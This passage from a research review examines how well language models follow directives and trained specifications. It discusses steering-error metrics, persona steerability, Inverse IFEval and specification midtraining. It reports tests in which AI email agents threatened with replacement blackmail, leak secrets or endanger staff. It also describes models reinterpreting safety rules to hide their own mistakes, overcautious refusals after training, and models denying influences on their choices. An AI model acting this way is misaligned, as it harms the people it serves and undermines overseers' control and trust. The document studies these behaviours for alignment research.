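A model that judges well under a new policy may still not follow it when writing, because the finished answers it judges already raise relevant considerations. If one reply to the hospital's visitor mentions the risk of infection, the judge only has to recognize that the risk matters under the directive. A model writing its own reply has to think of the risk, then weigh it against the visitor's request and everything else in the system prompt. Tests of judging also can't show whether training has unintended effects on a model's writing, such as changes in tone or length. PolicyShiftGuard, for example, outputs only a verdict and the category of any violation.

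A poor judge isn't necessarily a poor writer either. A model with cautious habits might protect the ward without being able to say which of two replies does so better. The most informative test would give one model the same pair of opposing principles, both as judge and as writer. If it judged correctly under each principle but wrote the same reply under both, it would need practice acting on principles rather than understanding them. The studies of guard models didn't test whether learning to judge a policy made a model better at following it.

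Hoover and colleagues tested whether a good judge could improve another model's writing. They had DynaGuard check answers from Ministral-8B, a small chat model, against IFEval's constraints, which were new to the judge. When DynaGuard found a violation, it explained the problem and Ministral tried again. This raised Ministral's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%, removing about 15% of its failures. Three other guard models gave no improvement. The remaining failures with DynaGuard would include violations that it missed and others that Ministral couldn't fix even after an explanation. Bell and colleagues' models, which check and revise their own drafts, can also fail in both ways.

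## Measurements of steerability in general-purpose models

Developers train general-purpose chat models on huge numbers of directives, mostly about everyday tasks and formats. If this training produced a general ability to follow directives, the models should also handle unusual combinations of features, adopt unfamiliar outlooks and drop their usual habits when asked. Researchers have tested all three. The results show how much steerability a deployer such as the hospital gets without further training, though they can't show which part of the original training produced an ability.

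### The distance between request and result

IFEval records whether a model met each constraint, so it can't detect what else changed in the answer. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured a distance instead. They asked models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and film synopses. Programs scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which made every text a point in a four-dimensional space. If z* is the point the user asked for and ẑ is the point the model reached, then

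steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

The error has two parts. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. *Side effects* are the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the change the model made.

In a made-up example, a text has a reading difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.3. The user wants a difficulty of 0.6 and no change in formality, but the model produces a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.7.

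- Steering error: √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41
- Miscalibration: 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25
- Side effects: 0.4 ÷ √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

The model made three-quarters of the requested change in reading difficulty, but it changed the formality even more, though the request didn't mention formality. This would look like a near success on a test that measured only reading difficulty.

The main test used 64 texts with 32 goals each, and each goal changed three of the four features. The prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much", and the team scored the results in equally coarse steps, so models didn't have to match exact numbers. The team also spread the goals evenly, so rare requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones such as "more formal and longer".

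The best Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Choosing levels at random gave 0.770. Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects, measured as the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, hardly improved with size. The lowest median for a single attempt was 0.718, so even the best model's typical rewrite was about 46 degrees from the requested direction.

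These models are now well out of date, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models. Newer models may do much better, but their high scores on pass-or-fail tests don't show that they do.

### How one directive changes another feature

When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, it usually also made the text more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

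A likely cause of this entanglement is that difficulty and formality usually occur together in the training data. Suppose 80% of the hard texts are formal, but only 30% of the easy ones. A model that responds to "make this harder" by writing a typical hard text will turn many informal texts formal, even though the request doesn't mention formality.

Only part of the entanglement came from the texts that the models had to rewrite. In a small check on Llama 3.1 8B, Chang and colleagues removed the statistical effect of the original text and the instruction, then measured the remaining correlations between features. Many had the opposite sign from those in the original texts, so the model itself was linking features. The check can't show whether the model learned these links in pretraining or later.

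Values could become entangled with surface features in the same way. If the friendly replies in a model's training data usually grant the request, telling the hospital's model to "be warm" could make it more willing to help the visitor with a cough get past the ward's desk. Telling it to "be brief" could make it leave out the warning about infection. A reply that gives patients less weight may look normal, so it would be harder to notice than one that is too formal. It would also leave the steering error unchanged unless concern for patients was one of the measured features. Chang and colleagues measured no values, so the size of such effects is unknown.

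Measuring values this way would also be harder, because even simple measurements can mislead. In one case, a trained model made a news story less formal by adding filler and slang, such as "totally getting roasted". The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, so the standard reading-difficulty formula rated the story 2.7 school grades harder, though many readers would probably have disagreed. A judge model's fairness score can also show a side effect that isn't real.

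### What reduces the error

Better prompts mostly improved calibration. With Llama 3.1 8B, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt explained how to make each change and no longer told the model to leave everything else alone. Telling the model to change nothing else reduced side effects under some prompts, but they stayed large.

Repeated attempts helped with both parts. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. Llama could therefore already write more accurate texts, but rarely did. Further gains were slow, as doubling the number of attempts never reduced the error by more than 0.031.

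Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain, in a simpler test where each request changed either reading difficulty or formality. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B on texts it had not seen in training.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| No training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for calibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
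| Reward for avoiding side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error reduced it by 60%, but all of the improvement was in calibration. The result for side effects is better than it looks, because before training the model returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged. An unchanged text has no side effects and a miscalibration of exactly 1, so copying improved the starting score for side effects without giving users any of the changes they wanted. The trained model stopped copying and made much larger changes, with only a slightly higher share of side effects.

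The third row shows a risk of training that rewards only what a program can check. Side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.366 when the reward covered only the requested feature. Pyatkin and colleagues' model similarly satisfied more constraints after training, but its answers got worse.

Chang and colleagues also gave the trained model requests to change both features at once, although its training had covered only single changes. Before training, side effects were 0.114 higher when the changes went in opposite directions than when they went in the same direction. Afterwards the gap was 0.005, which they interpret as more independent control. But the gap closed mainly because side effects on same-direction changes rose, from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on opposite changes hardly fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

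### Personas that move more easily in one direction

Personas bring the measurements closer to values. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 32 traits, such as agreeableness, political liberalism and the belief that the ends justify the means. They put statements typical of one end of a trait into the system prompt as principles that the model abides by. They then asked whether other statements about the trait were things the model would say, and compared its yes-or-no answers with those it gave without the principles. Their steerability index is

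index = (distance from default to the target end − distance from steered answers to the target end) ÷ distance between the two ends

An index of 0 means that the principles had no effect, and a negative index means that they pushed the model the wrong way.

Many of the models' defaults were already close to one end of a trait. Phi-3-mini's default on openness, for instance, left almost no room to move further in that direction. With one principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards the positive end of a trait and 0.56 towards the negative end. Granite 7B moved by only 0.05 and 0.16. Adding more principles usually increased the effect, and the more advanced models needed fewer of them.

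The index exaggerates some of these differences because it divides by the full range instead of the distance the model can still move. Suppose a model's default agreeableness is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreeable principles raise it to 1.0 and disagreeable ones lower it to 0.3. The indices are 0.2 and 0.5, which makes the model seem easier to steer towards disagreeableness, even though it moved as far as it could in the agreeable direction and only 63% of the way in the other. Part of the asymmetry that Miehling and colleagues found could reflect where the models started.

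Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* by looking at choices where the default is neutral. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, all now superseded. In one task, the model had to choose which of two groups to save from death, such as three rich people or five poor ones. The team asked each question with no cue, with a cue favouring one group and with a matching cue favouring the other. One cue was "A helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favor", followed by the name of the group.

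The cues shifted choices by 15.0 percentage points on average. In 44% of cases where a model had no clear default preference, it was significantly easier to steer in one direction than the other. On BBQ, the benchmark about social groups that Bell and colleagues also used, the figure was 39%, or 29% after correcting for the number of tests. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model with balanced answers is equally steerable in both directions.

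Some cues backfired, with 17.7% of the significant shifts in the life-saving task and 10.5% on BBQ going in the opposite direction from the cue. About three-quarters of GPT-5.2's significant shifts backfired when it didn't reason first, compared with almost none of DeepSeek's. In 78% of follow-up questions about these backfires, the models noticed the cue but denied that it had affected their choice. The hospital therefore shouldn't rely on asking its model whether a directive changes its behaviour.

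But most of these cues were not directives. A model may have good reason to ignore a survey or a user's remark about which group deserves to live. These weaker cues backfired most often, while role-play and worked examples backfired least. With value-based cues in everyday dilemmas, only 0.2% of significant shifts ran opposite to the cue. The high backfire rates are therefore better evidence about resistance to social pressure than about how models respond to a principle in a system prompt.

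In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) directly instructed eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to adopt political personas and respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which scores economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian to authoritarian. They varied the language, wording and answer format across 300 combinations. The larger models distinguished the personas more clearly, but the authoritarian-left persona did not move most models towards the authoritarian end.

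This could be another case of entanglement. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian by default, so a request for left-wing economics may have also produced libertarian social views. Debevc and colleagues also warn that a score near the centre doesn't prove that a model is moderate, because a model that answers at random also scores there. A small model could seem to follow a centrist persona perfectly while ignoring it.

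The personas also changed how models classified hate speech, although the model's size and the group under attack mattered more. So a directive about political outlook can affect decisions the deployer never meant to change, but in this case the effect was modest.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control over language features and personality at several levels of detail, and found that control weakened steadily as requests became more specific. Similarly, a model might follow "put the interests of people outside the conversation first" better than a precise rule about which outsiders come first and when. This is a guess, because the benchmark did not cover safety-critical topics.

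### Adapting to new information

The hospital could also steer its model by showing it how staff handled earlier visitors and letting it infer the policy. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) define *in-context steerability* as the ability to override prior expectations with new information in the prompt. They distinguish this from using examples to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation.

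They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, mostly tasks without a single right answer. In one, the model reads a person's answers to some questions from the World Values Survey and predicts that person's answer to the next. They compared the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with the developers' instruction-tuned versions. They tried three prompt formats for the tuned versions and used the best result.

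Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability that also included examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could evidently still use examples, but they had trouble when the examples called for something other than their usual answer.

The table gives results for the World Values Survey task. Each cell shows accuracy, then loss (lower is better). The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer.

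| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1%, 1.50 | 40.4%, 4.10 | 42.6%, 1.36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1%, 1.74 | 40.6%, 4.35 | 44.3%, 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6%, 1.57 | 39.4%, 1.76 | 41.7%, 1.42 |

Instruction tuning lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points here, but it made the probabilities much worse for two of the models. A loss of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the person's real answer, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2%. The tuned Gemma model chose correctly almost as often as before, but it was far too confident when it was wrong.

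Overconfidence could make a model hard to steer. If a model starts out favouring its usual answer by 3 to 1, evidence that is three times as likely under the alternative makes it undecided, but at 50 to 1 the evidence has to be 50 times as likely. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that such strong expectations may explain the loss of steerability, but they didn't test this against other explanations, such as too much training on tasks with one right answer.

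Their alternative, Spectrum Tuning, starts from the pretrained model. Each training sequence describes a task and then gives examples from the same person or process, in random order. The model learns to predict each answer in turn. For the first answer it has only the description, so it has to spread its probability over all plausible answers. It can then adjust with each new example. A fifth of the sequences leave out the description, so the model must rely on the examples.

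On held-out tasks from different sources, Spectrum Tuning reduced the loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons with the pretrained models and tied in the other. Accuracy was about the same in ten comparisons, better in three and worse in two. The training therefore mostly kept the pretrained models' steerability and improved their confidence.

Spectrum tuning also seems able to repair models after instruction tuning. The team applied it to the instruction-tuned versions and compared average multiple-choice losses, setting the loss of the standard Spectrum-tuned models to 1.00. On that scale, the pretrained models scored 1.19, the instruction-tuned models 2.62, and the repaired models 1.08, so ordinary instruction tuning had evidently not destroyed the ability to adapt.

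The team also trained pretrained models on 3,900 sequences of ordinary tasks with single right answers, in the same format as the more varied tasks. The average loss was 1.03, the same as with 3,900 sequences of the varied tasks. Practice in learning from a series of examples seems to have helped more than exposure to varied opinions, although the varied tasks helped models match the spread of opinions in a population.

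The Spectrum-tuned models often failed to obey simple limits such as "In five words", which instruction-tuned models handle much better. A model can evidently be good at adapting to unfamiliar preferences but bad at obeying directives about form, which is evidence against a single general skill of being steerable. This evidence is limited because the models inferred preferences mostly from examples, and a tuned model that does this poorly could still follow a written principle well.

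### Directives that go against trained habits

A model can appear to follow a directive when it would have done the same thing anyway. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses directives that oppose what models usually learn in fine-tuning. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in eight categories. Judge models scored the answers, and in a check their scores matched human experts' scores 98% of the time. The table shows English scores for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and for versions of Qwen3-235B with and without reasoning.

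| What the model has to do | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Qwen3, no reasoning (%) | Qwen3, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point out that a question is flawed | 57 | 60 | 35 | 6 |
| Include deliberate errors in a text | 88 | 84 | 36 | 57 |
| Write code without comments | 83 | 84 | 85 | 80 |
| Avoid the usual format, such as lists | 68 | 73 | 22 | 58 |
| Answer some questions wrongly on purpose | 79 | 75 | 22 | 58 |
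| Avoid a familiar solution pattern | 71 | 65 | 47 | 40 |
| Follow an instruction that changes midway | 85 | 78 | 59 | 65 |
| Answer from a premise that contradicts the facts | 82 | 77 | 52 | 69 |
| Overall | 76 | 74 | 40 | 54 |

These scores are from 2025 and are weak evidence about the best current models, but the differences within the table are still informative. Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth of the 15 models compared on IFEval and fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. It followed ordinary constraints well, but when asked for ten pieces of advice without lists or separate paragraphs, it would often use its usual format anyway. Good performance on familiar directives doesn't guarantee that a model will depart from its habits when told to.

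Some habits were easier to break. Even the version without reasoning left comments out of code 85% of the time when asked. This request may be more common in training, since programmers sometimes want code without comments but few people ask for deliberate spelling mistakes.

Reasoning raised Qwen3's overall score from 40% to 54% in English and from 43% to 71% in Chinese, perhaps because it gives the model a chance to detect the unusual request before responding in its usual way. However, it lowered the English score for flawed questions from 35% to 6%. One of these questions asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if they make 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The question doesn't tell the model to look for mistakes, so a model that picks the nearest option is arguably following the instruction. This category tests whether models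 detect errors, and including it in the total makes it less clear what the test measures.

Some resistance may also come from a model's values rather than its stylistic habits. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored only 33% in English and 14% in Chinese when told to give wrong answers on purpose, but at least 59% in every other category. Its training to be accurate may have been hard to override. The request was harmless and the user wanted wrong answers, but a developer might want the same resistance in other situations.

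The hospital's directive also goes against a trained habit, because chat models learn to help the person they are talking to. *Inverse IFEval* is therefore probably a better predictor than IFEval of whether a model will follow the directive, although none of Inverse IFEval's eight categories concerns whose interests count.

A more precise measure would look only at cases where the new directive and the old habit lead to different decisions. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) defines such a measure for policies:

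override success rate = conflicts in which the new policy wins ÷ all conflicts between the new and old policies

For each failure, the study also records the probability the model gave to the start of its old answer. Suppose the hospital's model keeps telling visitors how to get onto the ward. If the start of that answer has a probability of 55%, the model is almost as likely to begin differently, and clearer wording might be enough. At 99%, the hospital will probably need a different model or further training.

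### Consistency across close variants

A deployer also needs a directive to keep working when users phrase things differently. GPT-5's drop on close variants of IFEval prompts, described earlier, was the smallest relative drop among the 46 models that Dong and colleagues tested in December 2025. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, passing 58.0% of the original prompts but all ten versions of only 22.2%. More accurate models aren't always more consistent. Gemma 3 27B ranked seventeenth of 26 open models on the original prompts but seventh on passing all ten versions.

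Rewording caused GPT-5 the least trouble. It passed the original and all three rephrasings 90.4% of the time, compared with 88.7% when the three variants changed a number or the task, and 86.5% when they added a harmless extra request.

Dong and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of data. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, slightly lowered its consistency. Training on further variants of IFEval prompts raised the share of prompts on which it passed all ten versions to above 45%. This suggests that more instruction data doesn't automatically make a model more consistent, but the second method had large advantages. Its training prompts were variants of the same originals as the test prompts, and the team removed only exact matches. Its answers also came from the much stronger Llama 3.3 70B, while Alpaca's older answers may have been worse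 than what the model could already write.

Dong and colleagues asked two Qwen models how confident they were that they would follow each prompt, and the answers predicted compliance hardly better than guessing. When a prompt that Qwen3-8B followed was paired with one it didn't, the model gave the followed prompt the higher confidence rating only 55% of the time. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations identified the followed prompt 76% of the time, so the activations held some information about compliance that the model's stated confidence barely reflected.

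Retrying worked best. When a program picked out successful answers, Qwen3-4B with three attempts per prompt was more consistent than Llama 3.3 70B with one. For a directive about values, a judge model would have to pick the answers, and it would need to be consistent too. The hospital could test for consistency by describing the visitor's cough as a cold, a fever or an allergy, varying how he asks to get in, and having people grade the replies. A directive that worked for "cough" but not for "cold" would be of little use on an infection ward.

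## Training on a specification and its effect in new situations

A deployer such as the hospital can usually give a model a principle only by putting it in the prompt. A developer can also train a whole specification into the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. If the training works, the model follows the specification even when no one mentions it. But the model has to infer the principles largely from example conversations, and a set of examples nearly always fits several principles.

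Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 conversations in which it declines to help visitors get past the desk of an infection ward. The examples fit "protect the patients" and "never discuss building security" equally well. The two principles lead to different answers when a nurse who has lost her pass needs to reach a patient quickly. More refusals to visitors wouldn't show which principle the model had learned.

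### Which value the examples teach

To settle such questions in advance, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and the usual supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. The documents are meant to teach the model what the specification contains and why, and the example conversations to teach it to act accordingly.

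They demonstrated this with two specifications that contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one specification, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

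The two copies generalised differently. The copy that had read about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The copy that had read about American culture endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why this happens, although a model in training follows it only loosely. For two possible values A and B,

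odds of A over B after the examples = odds before × (probability of the examples under A ÷ probability under B)

If both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, the fraction is 1 and the examples leave the odds unchanged. If the documents make affordability nine times as likely as American culture, it will still be nine times as likely after any number of these conversations. To shift the odds, the examples would have to include a case where the two values predict different preferences, such as a choice between a cheap French cheese and an expensive American one.

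The cheese conversations still mattered, since copies trained on the documents but given only general instruction tuning generalised less well. This also fits the formula, because although the conversations can't distinguish between the two values, they can distinguish a model that acts on a value from one that has only been trained on documents about it.

Practice on something trivial spread to matters of value, as a developer training on word counts would hope. But the documents, rather than the cheese conversations, determined which value the model adopted, and someone had to write them with that value in mind. Neither copy received a directive at test time, so the experiment shows how a developer can choose a model's defaults, but not how easily anyone could steer the model away from them later.

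### From conversations to actions

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, *agentic misalignment*. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The training conversations were short, with one question and one answer, so long tasks with tools and a threat to the model itself were new.

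The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The comparison method, training on example conversations that included written reasoning, is the first stage of *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI uses. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

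| Model | Before (%) | Reasoned examples only (%) | Documents, then examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The documents greatly reduced misconduct in the older model. But in Qwen3-32B, training only on examples with written reasoning removed about three-quarters of the misconduct, which left less for the documents to reduce. In both models, training on the documents and then on examples without written reasoning still reduced misconduct more than training only on examples with reasoning.

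More example conversations can also close the gap. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Midtraining on the documents did better at every size. Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many examples to match it, and Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many, or 10 times as many if the examples included reasoning. But with enough reasoned examples, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents. These multiples leave out the training on the documents themselves, and each setting was trained only once.

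The test measured how the model acted when its self-preservation was threatened, a situation held out from training. The value itself was not held out, because the specification discussed self-preservation at length. The model generalised impressively from conversation to action, which is mostly what a developer needs from a specification that stays the same. The result is weaker evidence about how the model would handle a principle that the specification never mentioned.

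A team at Google DeepMind adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. It wrote a list of desirable traits, trained the model on documents describing a Gemini with those traits, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that showed them. The team used four tests unlike the training conversations. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm his delusions. In another, an auditing model had five turns to provoke a violation of a given trait. The example conversations improved the results on all four tests. The documents improved the results on most of them, often adding to the gains from the conversations. The team found the method harder to use on this model and spent weeks on versions that failed or damaged the model's other abilities.

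In the early failures, the models could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer connection between knowledge and conduct in Anthropic's experimental models. Models that recalled Claude's constitution better also gave better open-ended answers about values and blackmailed less often in the email-agent test. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

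### Reasons, more rules or more varied examples

Developers disagree about what a specification should contain to work in unforeseen situations. One view is that reasons generalise better than rules, because a model can use the reason behind a rule to decide what to do when no rule applies. Anthropic has moved in this direction. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Claude's 2023 constitution consisted of short, precise rules for choosing between responses, taken from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current constitution favours broad values and good judgment.

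The opposing view is that values are too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation, and that more rules would leave fewer gaps. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to this view, though its latest revision also aims for good judgment. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says that models need to understand human values to act well in situations their instructions "don't explicitly address". The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these are still rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character.

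Li and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by writing three specifications around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for each rule, and one added many subrules. The last two were the same length, and all three had equal amounts of training data. Both additions reduced misconduct in the email-agent tests.

The clearest difference was in *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, a hospital's model might cite patient confidentiality as a reason to hide its own mistake from the patient's doctor.

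| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 (%) | Policy misuse, Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

Reasons did better than subrules here, which makes sense because a model is less likely to twist a rule if it has learned what the rule is for. But the evidence covers only one kind of faulty reasoning, two models and five rules. It supports adding reasons to rules but doesn't show that reasons could replace them, because every version kept the five rules.

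There is stronger evidence that examples work better when they include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to their tests. In each scenario, the model could reach a goal by unethical means but declined. This training reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. In these answers the model also declined, but it explained the ethics of the choice more fully. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

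The training also didn't have to resemble the test. In another dataset, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gives a thoughtful answer, so the model has no decision of its own to make. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misconduct to about 1%, which took about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

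The rewriting could have improved more than the answers' reasoning, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasons. The main evidence that reasons help also comes from researchers at or funded by Anthropic, whose constitution relies on reasons. Google DeepMind's results offer some outside support. The team suspects that a document explaining how to trade off traits worked better than a plain list, but it didn't test this separately.

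Another proposed remedy is to train on many more kinds of decision and vary the surrounding details. It assumes that a model behaves badly in a new situation mainly because nothing in its training was close enough. Kutasov and colleagues also found some support for this approach. They took harmful requests from ordinary chats and, without changing the requests, added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the requests didn't need. Training on the mixture made scores on the agentic tests improve slightly faster, although the model never had to act as an agent in training.

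One problem with using breadth as the main remedy is that developers need to test models on the same situations they most want to cover in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied less on imitating the test. Its near-zero score on the test was therefore a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

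The other problem is that a model can overgeneralize from examples that are each reasonable. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it trained the model on conversations where it did. Gemini then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". If a trait is appropriate in every example, the simplest rule for the model to learn is to always show it. The remedy is to include examples where the trait should be absent, much as CoSAlign did with its contrasting rules.

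Breadth and reasons complement each other, because a reason helps only if the model learns to apply it in more than one setting. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents, reasoned conversations and varied environments added to one another. The hospital can't use any of these methods, so it would have to hope that the developer's reasons happen to support the hospital's directive.

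### Training stated rules and behaviour to agree

A model can describe a principle well and still act against it. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handled requests involving discrimination. The model said it would not respond to requests that invoked stereotypes, but it then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

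Their method trains on such pairs. The model states a rule for a category of request and, separately, answers a request from that category. It doesn't see the rule when it answers. A jury of judges, all played by the same model with different ethical outlooks, scores how well the answer fits the rule. Reinforcement learning then changes the behaviour to fit the rule, the rule to fit the behaviour, or both:

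total loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Training changes only the model's behaviour when λ = 1 and only its stated rules when λ = 0. A model could satisfy this objective by adopting a stated rule of refusing everything and then following it, so Pres and colleagues added a penalty for refusals that the rule doesn't call for.

The training set contained 756 requests from eight categories. It excluded two whole categories, hate speech and vulnerable audiences, and two principles from categories that stayed in training. The jury's consistency scores rose on both held-out sets, whether training changed behaviour, rules or both.

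As an independent check of the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse a request, with and without seeing the model's stated rule. The third column of the table below uses the formula for the share of remaining errors removed, where 1 means the rule made every prediction correct and a negative number means it made the predictions worse. For the second column, Gemini wrote new requests that the rule implied the model would refuse.

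| What training changed | Expected refusals that occurred (%) | Prediction errors the rule removed | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | −0.09 | 1 to 3 |
| Stated rules | 92 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Behaviour | 62 | −0.29 | 10 |
| Both | 91 | 0.66 | 7 |

Changing the rules worked very well. After this training, the model's description of itself predicted well what it would refuse. In a separate test with no judges, the model learned to imitate flips of biased coins and then to state each coin's bias. For coins left out of the consistency training, the R² between stated and actual bias rose from 0.24 to 0.64, so lenient judging can't fully explain the improvement in self-description.

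The evidence that behaviour came to follow the rules is weaker. Compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Some of the gain in consistency on hate speech could therefore come from general caution, since a model that refuses more will match any rule that calls for refusal. The stated rules also misled Gemini more after behaviour training than before. A baseline that rewarded good behaviour without showing the judge any rule matched expected refusals slightly better.

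A test of steerability should check whether the model follows rules it did not write. The model wrote the rules in this experiment, so they probably reflected principles it already had. A better test would replace some of them with opposite but harmless rules and see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

### Faults in the model and faults in the specification

Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI follow their developers' specifications much better than older ones did. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. For each statement, an auditing model held long conversations with the tested model and pressed it to violate the statement. The researchers also searched separately for violations in single replies, then checked all suspected violations against the text of the specification. The violation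 rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

This shows progress in new situations, but the principles were the ones developers train on. Jakkli and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the progress came from training on the specification, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested. Some of the remaining failures occurred when a deployer had given the model a persona and a user asked whether they were talking to an AI. The deployer's instructions then conflicted with the honesty principle the model had been trained on. Conflicts between a system prompt and a specification evidently remain hard even for models that follow each one well on its own.

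Some failures come from flaws in the specification itself. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, an internet company asks whether it should charge poor rural customers less. Claude Opus 4's answer strongly favoured equal access, while GPT-4.1's stressed profit. Twelve models from four companies were tested, and more than 70,000 of the requests received sharply opposed answers.

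Five OpenAI models, judged against OpenAI's own specification, all violated it 5 to 13 times as often on the requests where answers varied most. This is more telling than disagreement between companies' models, which is expected because each company has its own specification. If five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that the principle of assuming good intentions often contradicts the safety restrictions. The visitor with a cough is such a case, since he may have an innocent reason for asking how to reach the ward.

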